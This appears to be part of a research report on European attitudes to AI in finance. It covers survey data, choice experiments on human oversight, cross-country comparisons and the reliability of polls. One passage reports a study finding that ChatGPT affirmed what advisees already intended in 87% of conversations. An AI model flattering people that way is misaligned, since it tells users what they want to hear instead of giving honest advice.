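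The contrast with bunq's result may come from what people were able to compare. In three experiments on automated decisions, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, found that the style of explanation mattered mainly to people who saw several styles. Survey respondents see "explains its reasoning" next to the alternatives, while customers usually see only one explanation, or none.

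### A human who errs or a machine that doesn't

IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) appears to show that accuracy hardly matters to people. The Spanish university surveyed 3,010 adults in ten European countries through online panels in October 2025. Asked to choose between "a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes" and "an AI boss who is flawless", 90.3% chose the human and 9.7% chose the AI.

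The question described an AI boss that makes no errors, so if respondents accepted that premise, fear of errors can't explain why they chose a human boss. Many may not have accepted it, since nobody has experience of a flawless AI and it is hard to imagine what a flawless boss would do. Besides making decisions, a boss also trains people, notices when they are struggling and can be persuaded to give them a day off. The question didn't offer a human boss who uses AI, which might have been the most popular answer. The result is strong evidence that people want to work for a human, but weak evidence about who they think should assess a loan.

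In the same survey, 81.2% of respondents answered no to "Would you let an AI manage your personal finances (e.g. investments, savings)?" IE University reports this as people not trusting AI with their finances, though some may simply enjoy managing their own money. Respondents also weren't told whether they could approve or reverse the AI's decisions. KPMG's respondents were similarly reluctant, with 14% willing to leave the choice of the best mortgage entirely to AI.

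IE University describes these results as signs of "growing distrust". It writes new questions for the survey every year, so a single answer from 2025 can't show whether distrust is growing.

### Algorithm aversion and its opposite

Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's preference for human judgement over an algorithm's even though the algorithm performs better. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in 2015 with five experiments on forecasting. In most of them, participants predicted how well business students would do from their application data. Participants first saw forecasts by a statistical model, a human, both or neither, then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's future forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost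 confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) summarises later work by the same three researchers, which found that people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. This held even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecasts much, which suggests that people wanted some control rather than better results.

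In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite effect, which they named algorithm appreciation. Participants estimated things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and could revise their estimates after getting advice. They moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

The two findings are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and their alternative was advice from people with no special expertise. Dietvorst's participants became averse to the model after watching it make mistakes. Bank customers are in both positions, since hardly any of them ever see a credit model make an identifiable error, but many have seen a chatbot fail to release a blocked payment. That experience could make them wary of other bank software that works quite differently.

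*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent case of appreciation of AI advice. Some of the 572 participants decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity, and others served as advisers. Those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT rated their adviser as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than those who discussed it with another participant. The AI wrote about eight times as many words and gave more reasons. It also affirmed what the person was already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

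Donations, however, didn't differ detectably between the groups, averaging about £26 after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a human and £30 without advice. Trust in an adviser is therefore a poor guide to its influence. The human advisers were ordinary participants, so someone who prefers ChatGPT to them may still prefer a mortgage adviser to ChatGPT.

### What people would give up for a human

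Choice experiments measure how much a feature matters to people by having them weigh it against others. Respondents choose between two options that differ at random in several respects. From thousands of these choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature changes an option's chance of being picked.

Wang and colleagues applied this method to hiring in 2026. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to imagine that an AI system would screen their application, then showed each one eight pairs of systems and asked them to choose one from each pair. The systems varied in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and which safeguards they offered.

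| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that applicants choose it |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human decides among those who pass an AI screening | 25.7 points |
| A human looks again after a rejection, if the applicant asks | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can request a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
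| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 points |

Applicants valued having a human decision-maker about as much as sparing one in five qualified people a wrongful rejection. They valued review on request roughly half as much, and an explanation slightly less than review. The audit, the only safeguard on the list that doesn't apply to an applicant's own case, came last.

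*Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) found a much smaller effect for bank loans. American respondents each compared ten pairs of decision-makers, and for 1,416 of them every pair consisted of a human bank manager and an algorithm. Each decision-maker was described by its default rate and the shares of white and minority applicants it wrongly refused. When performance was equal on average, people chose the human about 52% of the time and the algorithm about 48%, a gap of 4.3 percentage points. A default rate one percentage point lower had about the same effect, so an algorithm could make up for not being human with a very small gain in performance.

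Both studies used American samples, so nationality doesn't explain the gap between 27 and 4 points. Wang's respondents were choosing how a system would judge them, while Bansak and Paulson's were judging a lender from the outside and may have worried more about unpaid loans. The options also differed, since job seekers could choose an AI and a human working together, which sounds better than either alone, while participants in the loan experiment had to choose one or the other. A European borrower thinking about her own application is like the job seekers in that she is the one being judged.

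Speed seems to matter too. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on refused loans, by Henrietta Lyons and three co-authors, in which people gave more weight to the type and speed of a review than to who carried it out. A bank that offers a human review that takes six weeks may therefore satisfy fewer customers than it expects.

The evidence on price is thinner. *The service attributes of robo-advisors*, another choice experiment, found that higher annual fees made customers less likely to choose a robo-adviser and additional human assistance made them more likely to. Older and wealthier customers valued the assistance more. Robo-advice is attractive largely because it is cheap, so providers would need to know how large a fee would cancel out the appeal of a human. They can't work that out from the direction of the two effects alone.

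The best European evidence comes from real bank customers rather than hypothetical choices. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a German savings bank, one of the country's largest according to HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work. Some customers received investment advice from AI alone, while others received AI advice through a banker who had the final say on it. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, even though the advice was no better. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the banker's presence, which made the advice more appealing and customers more comfortable with their decision.

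The German result is based on what people did, so it avoids the main weakness of survey answers. But if a banker's presence reassures customers without improving the advice, it could reassure them just as much about bad advice.

### Better decisions or someone answerable?

People might want a human involved because they expect better decisions, or because they want someone to be accountable for the decision, regardless of its accuracy. Both motives appear in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analyses written submissions on how people should be able to challenge algorithmic decisions. It links calls for human review to human dignity and to distrust of algorithmic decisions.

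Under the two readings, people would react differently to a more accurate model. Suppose human reviewers correct half of wrongful rejections. They would then correct five decisions per 100 qualified applicants if the model wrongly rejects 10% of them, and fifteen if it wrongly rejects 30%. If people value review only for the errors it corrects, they should value it about three times as much at the higher error rate.

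Wang and colleagues designed their experiment to test this, and applicants didn't value an appeal more when the system wrongly rejected a larger share of qualified applicants. Any change between the 10% and 30% error rates was smaller than three points in either direction. The advantage of having a human involved didn't grow either. It was 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 points at 20% and 23.9 points at 30%. Higher error rates also didn't make applicants care more about whether the human saw every application or only those that had passed the AI's screening.

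This is the strongest evidence that people want more than corrected mistakes, but it doesn't fully rule out that corrected mistakes are all they want. Respondents may have assumed that an employer with a bad system would also run bad appeals. Even the best system in the experiment wrongly rejected one in ten qualified people, so the results don't show how people would respond if errors were rare. Many respondents may also have valued an appeal without considering how often they would need it.

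Bansak and Paulson's loan experiment supports the first reading. About 38% of respondents believed that algorithms are both fairer than humans and better at keeping defaults low, and they chose the algorithm 54% of the time. Those who believed the same of humans chose the human 59% of the time. People mostly preferred whichever decision-maker they thought did the job better, even when they were shown performance figures. *Human-Robo-advisor collaboration in decision-making* (Mahmud, Islam and Krishnan, 2025) likewise found, in an experiment with 334 people, that information about a robo-adviser's performance affected how much they relied on it.

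The Dutch answers are consistent with people wanting human supervision for more than one reason. In KPMG's survey, 21% of respondents said AI can weigh things up more accurately than a human, and 49% said it can't. Since 84% want a human involved in every case, at least 35% of the sample want this but didn't say that AI is no more accurate. Some of them were neutral and may have leaned towards no. Still, doubts about accuracy can't easily explain the whole majority.

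In the FCA survey, 62% of British bank customers were highly concerned that AI would make mistakes that cost them money, and a similar share (67%) were highly concerned that it would leave them unprotected if something went wrong. Only 40% knew that they would have no formal route to complain after acting on investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot. Many of the other 60% might want more protection if they knew this.

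A supervisor also has to be answerable to the customer. In a lending experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, summarised by Wang and colleagues, adding a human supervisor to an algorithm didn't make its decisions seem fairer, but people did value explanations and a way to contest the outcome. A refused applicant can't turn to a supervisor she never sees. The evidence suggests that people facing a decision about themselves want a person who has to listen to them, even if the software is usually right. Whether that person would decide better than the model is a separate question.

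## How do attitudes differ between countries, and why?

People in Denmark, Finland and Sweden are the most favourable in the EU to AI at work, and also the most opposed to letting it dismiss workers. Romanians are among the least convinced that AI is good for society, yet more than a quarter of them view automatic dismissal positively. People can like AI and still want humans to make the important decisions, so a country's rank depends heavily on the question asked.

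### Which countries are the most favourable?

In spring 2024, Eurobarometer put the same questions about AI at work to an average of 980 people in each member state. These were the highest and lowest results:

| Question | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Positive effect on own job (workers only) | Malta 85%, Sweden 78%, Lithuania 76% | Portugal 56%, France 57%, Romania 61% |
| Positive view of robots and AI at work | Denmark 86%, Finland 80%, Sweden 79% | Greece 48%, Portugal 48%, France 53% |
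| AI can make accurate decisions at work | Slovakia 73%, Poland 70%, Lithuania 65% | Finland 32%, France 41%, Romania 43% |
| Positive view of monitoring workers | Malta 63%, Poland 50%, Latvia and Romania 47% | Germany 14%, Sweden 17%, Denmark and France 19% |
| Positive view of automatic dismissal | Poland 33%, Romania 28%, Cyprus 25% | Denmark 2%, Sweden 3%, Finland 4% |

Newspapers quote the first row most readily, and it is easy to misread. *AI use at work*, a Euronews article by Dell'Anna and Yilmaz, lists the shares for Malta, Sweden and Lithuania and then calls Romania the "most AI-diffident nation", with 32%. That figure is the share of Romanian workers who see a negative effect on their job, not the share who see a positive one, which is 61%. The question also covered other digital technologies, so Malta's 85% doesn't measure attitudes to AI alone.

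Romania has the largest share of workers who see harm, but Portugal has the smallest share who see a benefit, because 16% of Portuguese workers had no opinion. Among workers who gave an opinion, 70% in Portugal and 66% in Romania were positive.

Eight in ten Finns view robots and AI at work positively, but 64% deny that these technologies can make accurate decisions there, so at least 44% hold both views. They apparently welcome AI as a tool but doubt its decisions, which would also explain why so few Finns would let it dismiss people. Poles are far more likely to believe AI can make accurate decisions and also more likely to accept automatic dismissal. Romanians don't fit this explanation, since most of them don't believe in AI's accuracy either.

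Lithuania ranks third on the first question, but many Lithuanians are wary of machines replacing people. Kaunas University of Technology's *Lithuanians' attitudes towards the internet and AI* (2025) reports that 86% believe technology makes their life easier, while 64% would feel awkward communicating with AI rather than a human. Enthusiasm for technology at work is a poor guide to how many bank customers would miss having a human adviser.

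Rankings also change with the subject. Portugal is joint last on AI at work but second in the EU on trust in scientific research done with AI, at 58%, behind Denmark's 64% (Verian). In a September 2025 survey of about 7,300 people in the UK, France, Germany, Spain and Portugal, the consultancy Bain found that the Portuguese trusted generative AI most. The Portuguese seem to have doubts about AI at work rather than AI in general.

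### Rules, and trust in those who make them

Attitudes differ less between countries on regulating AI than on its uses, in that a majority in every country wants some control. In 2024, the share of people who agreed that robots and AI require careful management ranged from 97% in Finland and 95% in Sweden to 76% in Croatia and 67% in Romania. Agreement was again among the highest in the countries with the most favourable views of AI at work.

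In the 2026 Digital Decade survey, 84% of Maltese respondents favoured careful regulation of AI even if it constrains developers (MaltaToday). In Belgium the share was 80%, the same as in the EU as a whole, and 18% of Belgians preferred as few restrictions as possible (The Brussels Times). Sampling error could explain most of the gap between the two countries, since the Maltese sample had only 518 people. Malta also has the EU's highest daily use of generative AI, so heavy use has not reduced support for regulation there.

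An earlier survey for the bank ING, reported in *Why European consumers are split over the future of AI*, found a similar mood. In December 2023, Ipsos questioned at least 1,000 people in each of seven countries: Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain and Turkey. More people agreed than disagreed that AI is a danger to society, but more also agreed than disagreed that it is an opportunity. A large majority wanted strict regulation, even at the expense of some of AI's opportunities. ING published simple averages, which give Belgium the same weight as Germany, so the results do not show how the countries differ. The questions concerned society, growth and jobs, not banking.

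The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that takes no policy positions, asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Pew interviewed people in the ten European countries, nine EU members and the UK, by telephone between January and April 2025 (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*).

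Across the nine EU members surveyed, a median of 54% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively. In Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025), the results ranged from 71% in Germany and 68% in the Netherlands to 42% in Italy and 38% in Greece. In Britain, 56% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, slightly above the members' median. Only 22% of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 70% of Germans.

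The survey also asked how the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel. Half of Italians and 47% of Greeks were more concerned than excited, compared with 31% of Swedes and 29% of Germans. Excitement was not the most common answer in any country. These answers are a good basis for testing why countries differ because they come from one survey with one wording.

### Do people worry less where more of them use AI?

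Eurostat's figures on use come from national statistical institutes, which asked about 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 whether they had used a tool such as ChatGPT or Copilot in the previous three months, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026). Denmark had the highest share in the EU at 48%, followed by Estonia and Malta at 47%, and Romania had the lowest at 18%, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026). Outside the EU, the share was 56% in Norway and 47% in Switzerland.

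A rank correlation can test whether countries with more users have fewer worried people. It compares the order of the countries on two measures and runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). The table covers the nine countries that appear in both surveys. The exact figures on use are Eurostat data, as reproduced in *People who used generative AI tools (2025)* (2026) by the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. Rank 1 is the highest share in each column.

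| Country | Used generative AI (rank) | More concerned than excited (rank) | Trust own country to regulate AI (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 44.7% (1) | 34% (6) | 68% (2) |
| Greece | 44.1% (2) | 47% (2) | 22% (9) |
| Sweden | 42.0% (3) | 31% (8) | 55% (4.5) |
| Spain | 37.9% (4) | 39% (3) | 55% (4.5) |
| France | 37.5% (5) | 35% (5) | 47% (7) |
| Germany | 32.3% (6) | 29% (9) | 70% (1) |
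| Hungary | 29.6% (7) | 33% (7) | 56% (3) |
| Poland | 22.7% (8) | 37% (4) | 53% (6) |
| Italy | 19.9% (9) | 50% (1) | 37% (8) |

The calculation subtracts each country's rank for concern from its rank for use, which gives 1 − 6 = −5 for the Netherlands and 9 − 1 = 8 for Italy. The squares of the nine differences are 25, 0, 25, 1, 0, 9, 0, 16 and 64, which add up to 140. The correlation is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is this sum and n is the number of countries. This gives 1 − (6 × 140) / (9 × 80) = −0.17.

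A correlation of −0.17 is close to no relation. With nine countries, chance alone produces a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, about one time in twenty, so one this weak is unremarkable. Its sign also depends on Italy, where few people use AI and half are worried. Without Italy, the correlation becomes positive, at 0.19.

Greece's rank for use depends on the question, which is another reason for caution. Greece is among the EU's leaders when Eurostat asks about any use in three months, but in the 2026 Eurobarometer only 12% of Greeks used generative AI daily for work or study, the lowest share in the EU. Even if Greece ranked last on use instead of second, the correlation would be only −0.55.

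The purpose of use may help to explain the Greek results. Yanatma (2025) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and others* that 41% of Greeks used the tools privately but only 16% used them for work, while the Dutch shares were almost equal, at 28% and 27%. People who use AI only privately have had little chance to find out whether it improves their work. But use at work is higher in France (18.4%) than in Germany (15.8%), according to Euronews (2026), yet the French are among the most critical of AI at work in the EU.

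### Why a country is not a large person

AI use is more common in Greece than in Germany, and worry about AI is much more common. Within Greece, however, AI users tend to be less worried than non-users, so the difference between the two countries is not good evidence that using AI makes people anxious.

Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* reports that 59% of Greeks aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 18% of those under 35. The share was 20% among Greeks who are online almost constantly and 52% among those online less often. 82% of Greeks aged 16 to 29 had used generative AI, the highest share for that age group in the EU. The Greeks who use AI and those who worry about it are largely different people, so the young raise the national figure for use while older people raise the figure for concern.

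The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a pattern between groups also holds between the individuals in them. The near-zero correlation across the nine countries therefore doesn't prove that experience with AI is irrelevant to a person's attitude, and even a strong correlation wouldn't have proved that a bank could win over a sceptical customer by getting her to use a chatbot. Testing whether using AI changes a person's attitude would require following the same people before and after they started using it.

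### Digital skills and familiarity

Colin van Noordt, a researcher at KU Leuven whom Yanatma interviewed, thinks that generative AI use depends on a country's general digital foundation. In Denmark and Switzerland, people already had digital skills and were used to being online. He found less evidence that government policy explains the differences, since many countries with strong policy papers still have few users.

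Differences in digital skills do match the differences in attitudes between the countries at the extremes. In 2024, 91% of Swedes, 89% of Danes and 83% of Finns and Dutch people considered themselves sufficiently skilled in digital technologies for daily life, compared with 63% of Greeks, 60% of Hungarians and 56% of Romanians. CESSDA (2026), the consortium of European social science data archives, describes a similar pattern in a European Social Survey panel covering 11 countries in 2024 and 2025. The share who used AI at least several times a month for tasks such as writing ranged from about 17% in Hungary to 31% in Austria, and it was higher where people reported stronger digital skills.

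But both findings are better at explaining who uses AI than who likes it. The Dutch are among the most confident in their skills, yet 43% of them think recent digital technologies have a negative effect on society, one of the highest shares in the EU. Slovaks are among the least confident that they could benefit from online learning, yet 80% say robots and AI are good for society, second only to the Danes. Skills may also make people more selective about which uses of AI they accept. The Swedes, Danes and Dutch are very confident in their own abilities, and they are also among the firmest opponents of AI that monitors or dismisses workers.

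People who don't use generative AI cite a lack of need more often than a lack of skill. Across the EU, 64% of non-users told Eurostat that they didn't need it, while 14% didn't know how to use it and 9% hadn't known that it existed. Van Noordt suspects that some people who see no need may not know what the tools can do, though others do have no need for them.

Having heard about AI is a broader measure of familiarity than using it. Across all 25 countries, Poushter and colleagues found a strong correlation of 0.81 between income per head and the share of people who had heard a lot about AI. In the nine EU countries, the rank correlation between the share who had heard a lot and the share who were mainly concerned is about −0.6. This is stronger than the correlation with use, but nine countries are still too few to rule out chance. Italy is again an exception. About the same share of people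 had heard a lot about AI there (45%) as in Sweden, but a far larger share of Italians were worried.

### Trust in institutions

Differences in concern between countries most closely match differences in how many people trust their own country to regulate AI effectively, shown in the last column of the table. The rank correlation between trust and concern is about −0.8. Germany has the most trust and the least concern, while Greece and Italy have the least trust and the most concern. Leaving out either Greece or Italy weakens the correlation only to −0.74. Using trust in the EU to regulate AI, with all countries included, gives a correlation of −0.72.

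Trust in regulation and excitement about AI are also linked within countries. In Greece, 62% of those who were mainly excited about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*. Trust is therefore linked to attitudes in the same direction among individuals as among countries, whereas use of AI is not.

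People may worry less about AI because they expect the authorities to deal with the dangers, or they may doubt the authorities because they already worry about AI. A gloomy view of national life could also cause both the worry and the distrust. Few respondents can have judged AI regulation on its merits, since the EU's AI Act was only beginning to apply when Pew interviewed them. Many probably relied on their general opinion of the EU. Among Poles with a favourable view of the EU, 61% trusted it to regulate AI, against 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In Germany, 43% of supporters of the right-wing populist party AfD trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of everyone else.

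If trust does affect worry, telling customers that a public authority supervises the bank's AI should reassure them more in the Netherlands than in Greece, where a named person at the branch might work better. None of the surveys compared the two safeguards across countries.

### Age structure

Differences in age structure explain little of the variation between countries. Young people are more favourable to AI almost everywhere, so having an older population does make a country more sceptical, but only slightly. Among Europeans aged 15 to 24, 79% saw a positive effect of digital technologies on quality of life, against 49% of those aged 55 and over. If two countries were identical except that one had ten percentage points fewer people in the youngest group and ten more in the oldest, that country's overall figure would be three points lower, while the actual gap between the highest and lowest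 countries is 23 points.

Eurostat's figures on AI use allow a more direct check of whether age structure explains the differences between countries, because they can be compared within one age group. Among 16- to 29-year-olds, use ranges from 38% in Romania to 82% in Greece, a gap of 44 points, compared with 31 points in the population as a whole. Age structure is therefore probably not the main cause, since the gap would then be smaller among young people.

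Whether age or nationality matters more depends on the question, as these results from the 2024 Eurobarometer show.

| Answer | Aged 15–24 | Aged 55+ | Age gap | Highest and lowest country | Country gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive effect on quality of life | 79% | 49% | 30 points | 77% and 54% | 23 points |
| A good thing for society | 75% | 54% | 21 points | 84% and 53% | 31 points |
| Positive view of robots and AI at work | 74% | 54% | 20 points | 86% and 48% | 38 points |
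| Positive effect on own job | 71% | 61% | 10 points | 85% and 56% | 29 points |
| Need careful management | 87% | 83% | 4 points | 97% and 67% | 30 points |

The comparison somewhat overstates how much nationality matters relative to age, because the most extreme of 27 countries will tend to lie further apart than the most extreme of four age groups, partly through sampling error. Even so, the last row shows that views on careful management differ a great deal between countries but hardly at all between the young and the old.

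The age gaps in the table are EU-wide averages, and the gaps within individual countries can be much larger. In Pew's survey, older and younger Greeks were 41 points apart on concern about AI, almost twice the 21-point gap between Italy and Germany. Young Greeks were less concerned than the overall population of any of the nine countries. For a bank that serves customers across Europe, a young Greek customer's age would therefore be a better guide to her views on AI than her nationality.

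### National habits of answering

Some differences may come from how people respond to interviewers, and Portugal is the clearest example. There, 54% said digital technologies had a positive effect on their quality of life, tied with France and Romania for the lowest share in the EU. But a quarter of the Portuguese gave no opinion, so at most 21% saw a negative effect, compared with 31% in France and Romania. Among people who took a side, at least 72% of the Portuguese were positive, compared with 72% in the EU as a whole and 64% in both France and Romania.

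Romanians were among the least likely Europeans to agree that AI speeds up work, is useful for boring jobs and is good for society, but they were also the least likely to agree that it needs careful management. Someone who dislikes AI would be expected to reject the first three statements but accept the fourth, so perhaps some Romanians are reluctant to agree with any statement about AI.

The Maltese tend towards favourable answers. They gave the highest share of positive views in the EU on using digital technologies to monitor workers, assess their performance, select applicants and handle personal data. Their lead on the question about jobs may partly reflect this tendency. It could equally reflect real enthusiasm, given how much they use AI and that Malta was not among the three countries most favourable to automatic dismissal.

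A habit of agreeing or disagreeing with survey statements regardless of their content cannot explain the Nordic results. Finns agreed almost unanimously that AI needs careful management, but most rejected the claim that it can make accurate decisions. People answering out of habit would have responded similarly to both statements.

### Can anyone rank countries on AI in finance?

No survey yet supports a reliable ranking of European countries by their attitudes to AI in finance. The Dutch, Swiss and German surveys used different questions, so their results can't be used to rank the three countries.

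The best candidate for comparing countries is the EU insurance authority's question on whether people would trust AI recommendations, because its survey covers every member state. Even a full national breakdown would only rank countries by trust in AI advice about insurance and pensions. EOS, the debt collector, asked about more sensitive conversations in 11 countries, but it surveyed 400 people in each, so a gap of less than about seven points between two countries could plausibly be due to chance.

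bunq does offer a comparison on banking, in which 35% of people in the UK, 27% in Germany and 14% in Spain did not trust AI in banking at all. A gap of 21 points between the UK and Spain is too large to blame on chance. But in Pew's telephone survey, Britons and Spaniards were equally likely to be mainly concerned about AI, at 39%, and Germans were the least worried of the three. Spaniards may really make an exception for banks, or bunq may have reached unusually trusting Spaniards through its online survey. A probability sample with the same banking question in all three countries could settle which.

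## How reliable and comparable are the figures?

In 2026, 70% of Germans surveyed by Postbank rejected AI for money matters, while 49% of those surveyed by Bitkom said that using it was out of the question for them. In the 2024 Dutch survey, 22% were negative about financial institutions using AI. A campaigner could quote any of these figures as the share of the public that opposes AI in finance. The reasons for these large differences also affect most other figures on the subject.

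### What chance can explain

Anyone who questions a few thousand people instead of a whole country will be slightly wrong by luck alone. The margin of error is the range within which chance in sampling is likely to have moved a figure. For a share p in a sample of n people, the usual formula is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root gives the typical size of the chance error. Multiplying it by 1.96 makes the range wide enough to contain the true share in about 95 of 100 surveys. For Postbank, p is 0.70 and n is 3,050, so 0.70 times 0.30, divided by 3,050, is about 0.000069. The square root of that is 0.0083, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.

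| Survey | Result | Sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postbank, 2026 | 70% reject AI for transfers, investments or advice | 3,050 | ±1.6 points |
| Bitkom, 2026 | 49% rule out using AI in finance | 1,004 | ±3.1 points |
| Dutch authorities, 2024 | 22% are negative about financial institutions using AI | about 2,200 | ±1.7 points |

The margin of error for the difference between two surveys is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For the two German surveys this is √(1.6² + 3.1²), or about 3.5 points. The gap between them is 21 points, so chance can't explain it.

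Chance can easily explain smaller differences. Bitkom reports that online banking fell from 86% to 84% in a year, but a fall of less than about three points could be due to chance if the earlier sample was similar in size. Results for small groups are even less certain. gfs.bern found that 57% of Italian-speaking Swiss viewed the country's banks positively, but it questioned only 68 of them, so the margin of error is about 12 points and the true share may not be a majority.

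The formula assumes a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and everyone selected answers. Real surveys don't meet these conditions. Pollsters weight their data, counting some people's answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population, which usually increases the chance error. If weighting made Bitkom's 1,004 interviews only as informative as 700 unweighted ones, the margin for the 49% would grow from 3.1 to 3.7 points. The formula also doesn't include errors caused by people hanging up or by misleading questions, so the published margin is closer to a minimum than to a full measure of the uncertainty.

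### Whose use of AI, and how firm a refusal

The Dutch respondents judged what financial institutions do, while the Germans said what they would do themselves, which probably explains a large part of the gap between the two countries. Manchester Digital's *New GFT Banking Disruption Index on AI* reports that in a British survey by the technology firm GFT, 27% did not want their bank to use AI at all, and 61% were happy for banks to use it to support them. Only about a quarter of respondents in both the Netherlands and Britain were firmly against banks' own use of AI.

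Both German questions were about personal use, but Postbank named three tasks, including transfers, while Bitkom named none. Mentioning transfers may have put people off, because it suggests software with access to their account. ibi research, an institute at the University of Regensburg, also found consumers much more sceptical of AI that makes financial decisions by itself than of AI that informs or analyses. But transfers can't explain all of the reluctance. Postbank's 2025 figure covered only AI advice, with simple examples such as savings accounts and instalment loans, and just 35% were open to it in principle.

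How firmly people had to reject AI to be counted as opponents may matter more. Bitkom asked people whether using AI in finance was out of the question for them, and those who are merely unenthusiastic can answer no. If 35% of Germans are open to AI and 49% rule it out, about 16% are somewhere in between. Counting them as opponents brings Bitkom's figure to 65%, close to Postbank's 70%. This comparison is rough because it combines data from two years and two samples, and Fiedler's article on the 2026 study doesn't give Postbank's exact question.

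The survey by the FCA, the British regulator, shows the same contrast within one sample. In it, 52% would not use even a tool that only makes recommendations, but the FCA reports that only 24% said that nothing would persuade them to use AI in financial services. At least 28% of the sample therefore rejected the tool they read about without permanently ruling out AI in financial services.

Even survey figures on simple facts can depend on the format of the question. Fiedler reports Postbank figures showing that 43% of Germans use a banking app and 34% an online portal. In Bitkom's survey from the same spring, about 78% used an app. Bitkom let people name both. Postbank probably recorded only each person's main channel, since its two figures add up to roughly the share who bank online.

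### Room for the undecided

A slight majority of the Dutch were neutral or had no opinion. The shares might have been, for example, 52% undecided, 26% positive and 22% negative. If the interviewers had made the undecided choose, and they had split evenly, the negative share would have risen to 48%. That is close to the Swiss result, in which 47% saw AI in finance as a risk and only 9% were undecided. The Dutch and the Swiss could therefore hold the same opinions even though the figures differ.

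In the Netherlands, 15% of respondents were negative about AI in general in 2024, but 49% said in a separate KPMG survey that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but a 34-point shift seems unlikely. Someone who thinks the risks are larger can still answer "neutral" when a survey offers that option.

A middle option lets people without a view say so, but it also lets people with a mild opinion or little patience avoid choosing a side. The interview method can also affect how many people answer "don't know". Online respondents may see a button for it, while telephone interviewers may record that answer only when someone volunteers it.

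### A fraud filter or ChatGPT

People who give the same answer may have different technologies in mind. DNB and AFM write that AI "can be perceived in different ways", and describe types ranging from models that learn from labelled data to chatbots. Only 6% of the Dutch had a good idea of what their bank did with AI, so most of the others must have relied on whatever kind of AI came to mind.

German respondents probably pictured a chatbot when asked about AI. One statement in Bitkom's survey was about asking "an AI like ChatGPT" for advice, which may have influenced answers to the other statements. The Dutch respondents answered two years earlier, when fewer people had used such tools. A pollster could measure how much people's idea of AI affects their answers by reading a definition of AI in banking to a random half of the sample and comparing the two halves.

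### The pull toward agreement

Survey respondents tend to agree with statements more often than they would choose the same position from a list of alternatives. Some want to be polite to the interviewer, and others want to finish quickly. A statement also prompts people to think of reasons it might be true before reasons it might be false.

The habit of agreeing with any statement distorts the figures for unpopular views the most. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of respondents agree with anything. If 84% agree with a statement, the share among everyone else is (84 − 10) / 90, or 82%. But if 27% agree, as they did with Bitkom's statement about wanting AI to take over most of their financial decisions, the share among everyone else is only 19%. Surprisingly large minorities in agree-or-disagree questions therefore deserve more suspicion than large majorities.

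Eurobarometer has used both formats. In 2024, 84% agreed that robots and AI require careful management, a statement that people who agree with everything would also have accepted. In 2026, respondents had to choose between careful regulation and as few restrictions as possible, and 80% chose regulation. The questions differ too much for the four-point gap to show how far the tendency to agree raised the 2024 figure, but politeness can't be the main reason people favour control. The choice format also has weaknesses, because people may favour whichever option they hear first, and those who want something in between can't say so.

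ING found that more people agreed than disagreed that AI is a danger, and likewise that it is an opportunity. This could be because some people agree with statements out of habit, or because they really see AI as both. To separate these explanations, a pollster could ask half of the sample whether they agree that AI is a danger and the other half whether they agree that it is not. If the two agreeing shares added up to clearly more than 100%, some people would have to be agreeing out of habit.

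### People the pollsters can't reach

Eurobarometer's home interviews are expensive but reach people who never go online. An online panel leaves them out, and weighting only partly solves the problem. If a panel has too few members over 75, the pollster can give their answers more weight. But all of these members use the internet, while only 35% of Germans that age bank online. The weighted sample then has the right share of people over 75, but they are more used to digital services than is typical for their age.

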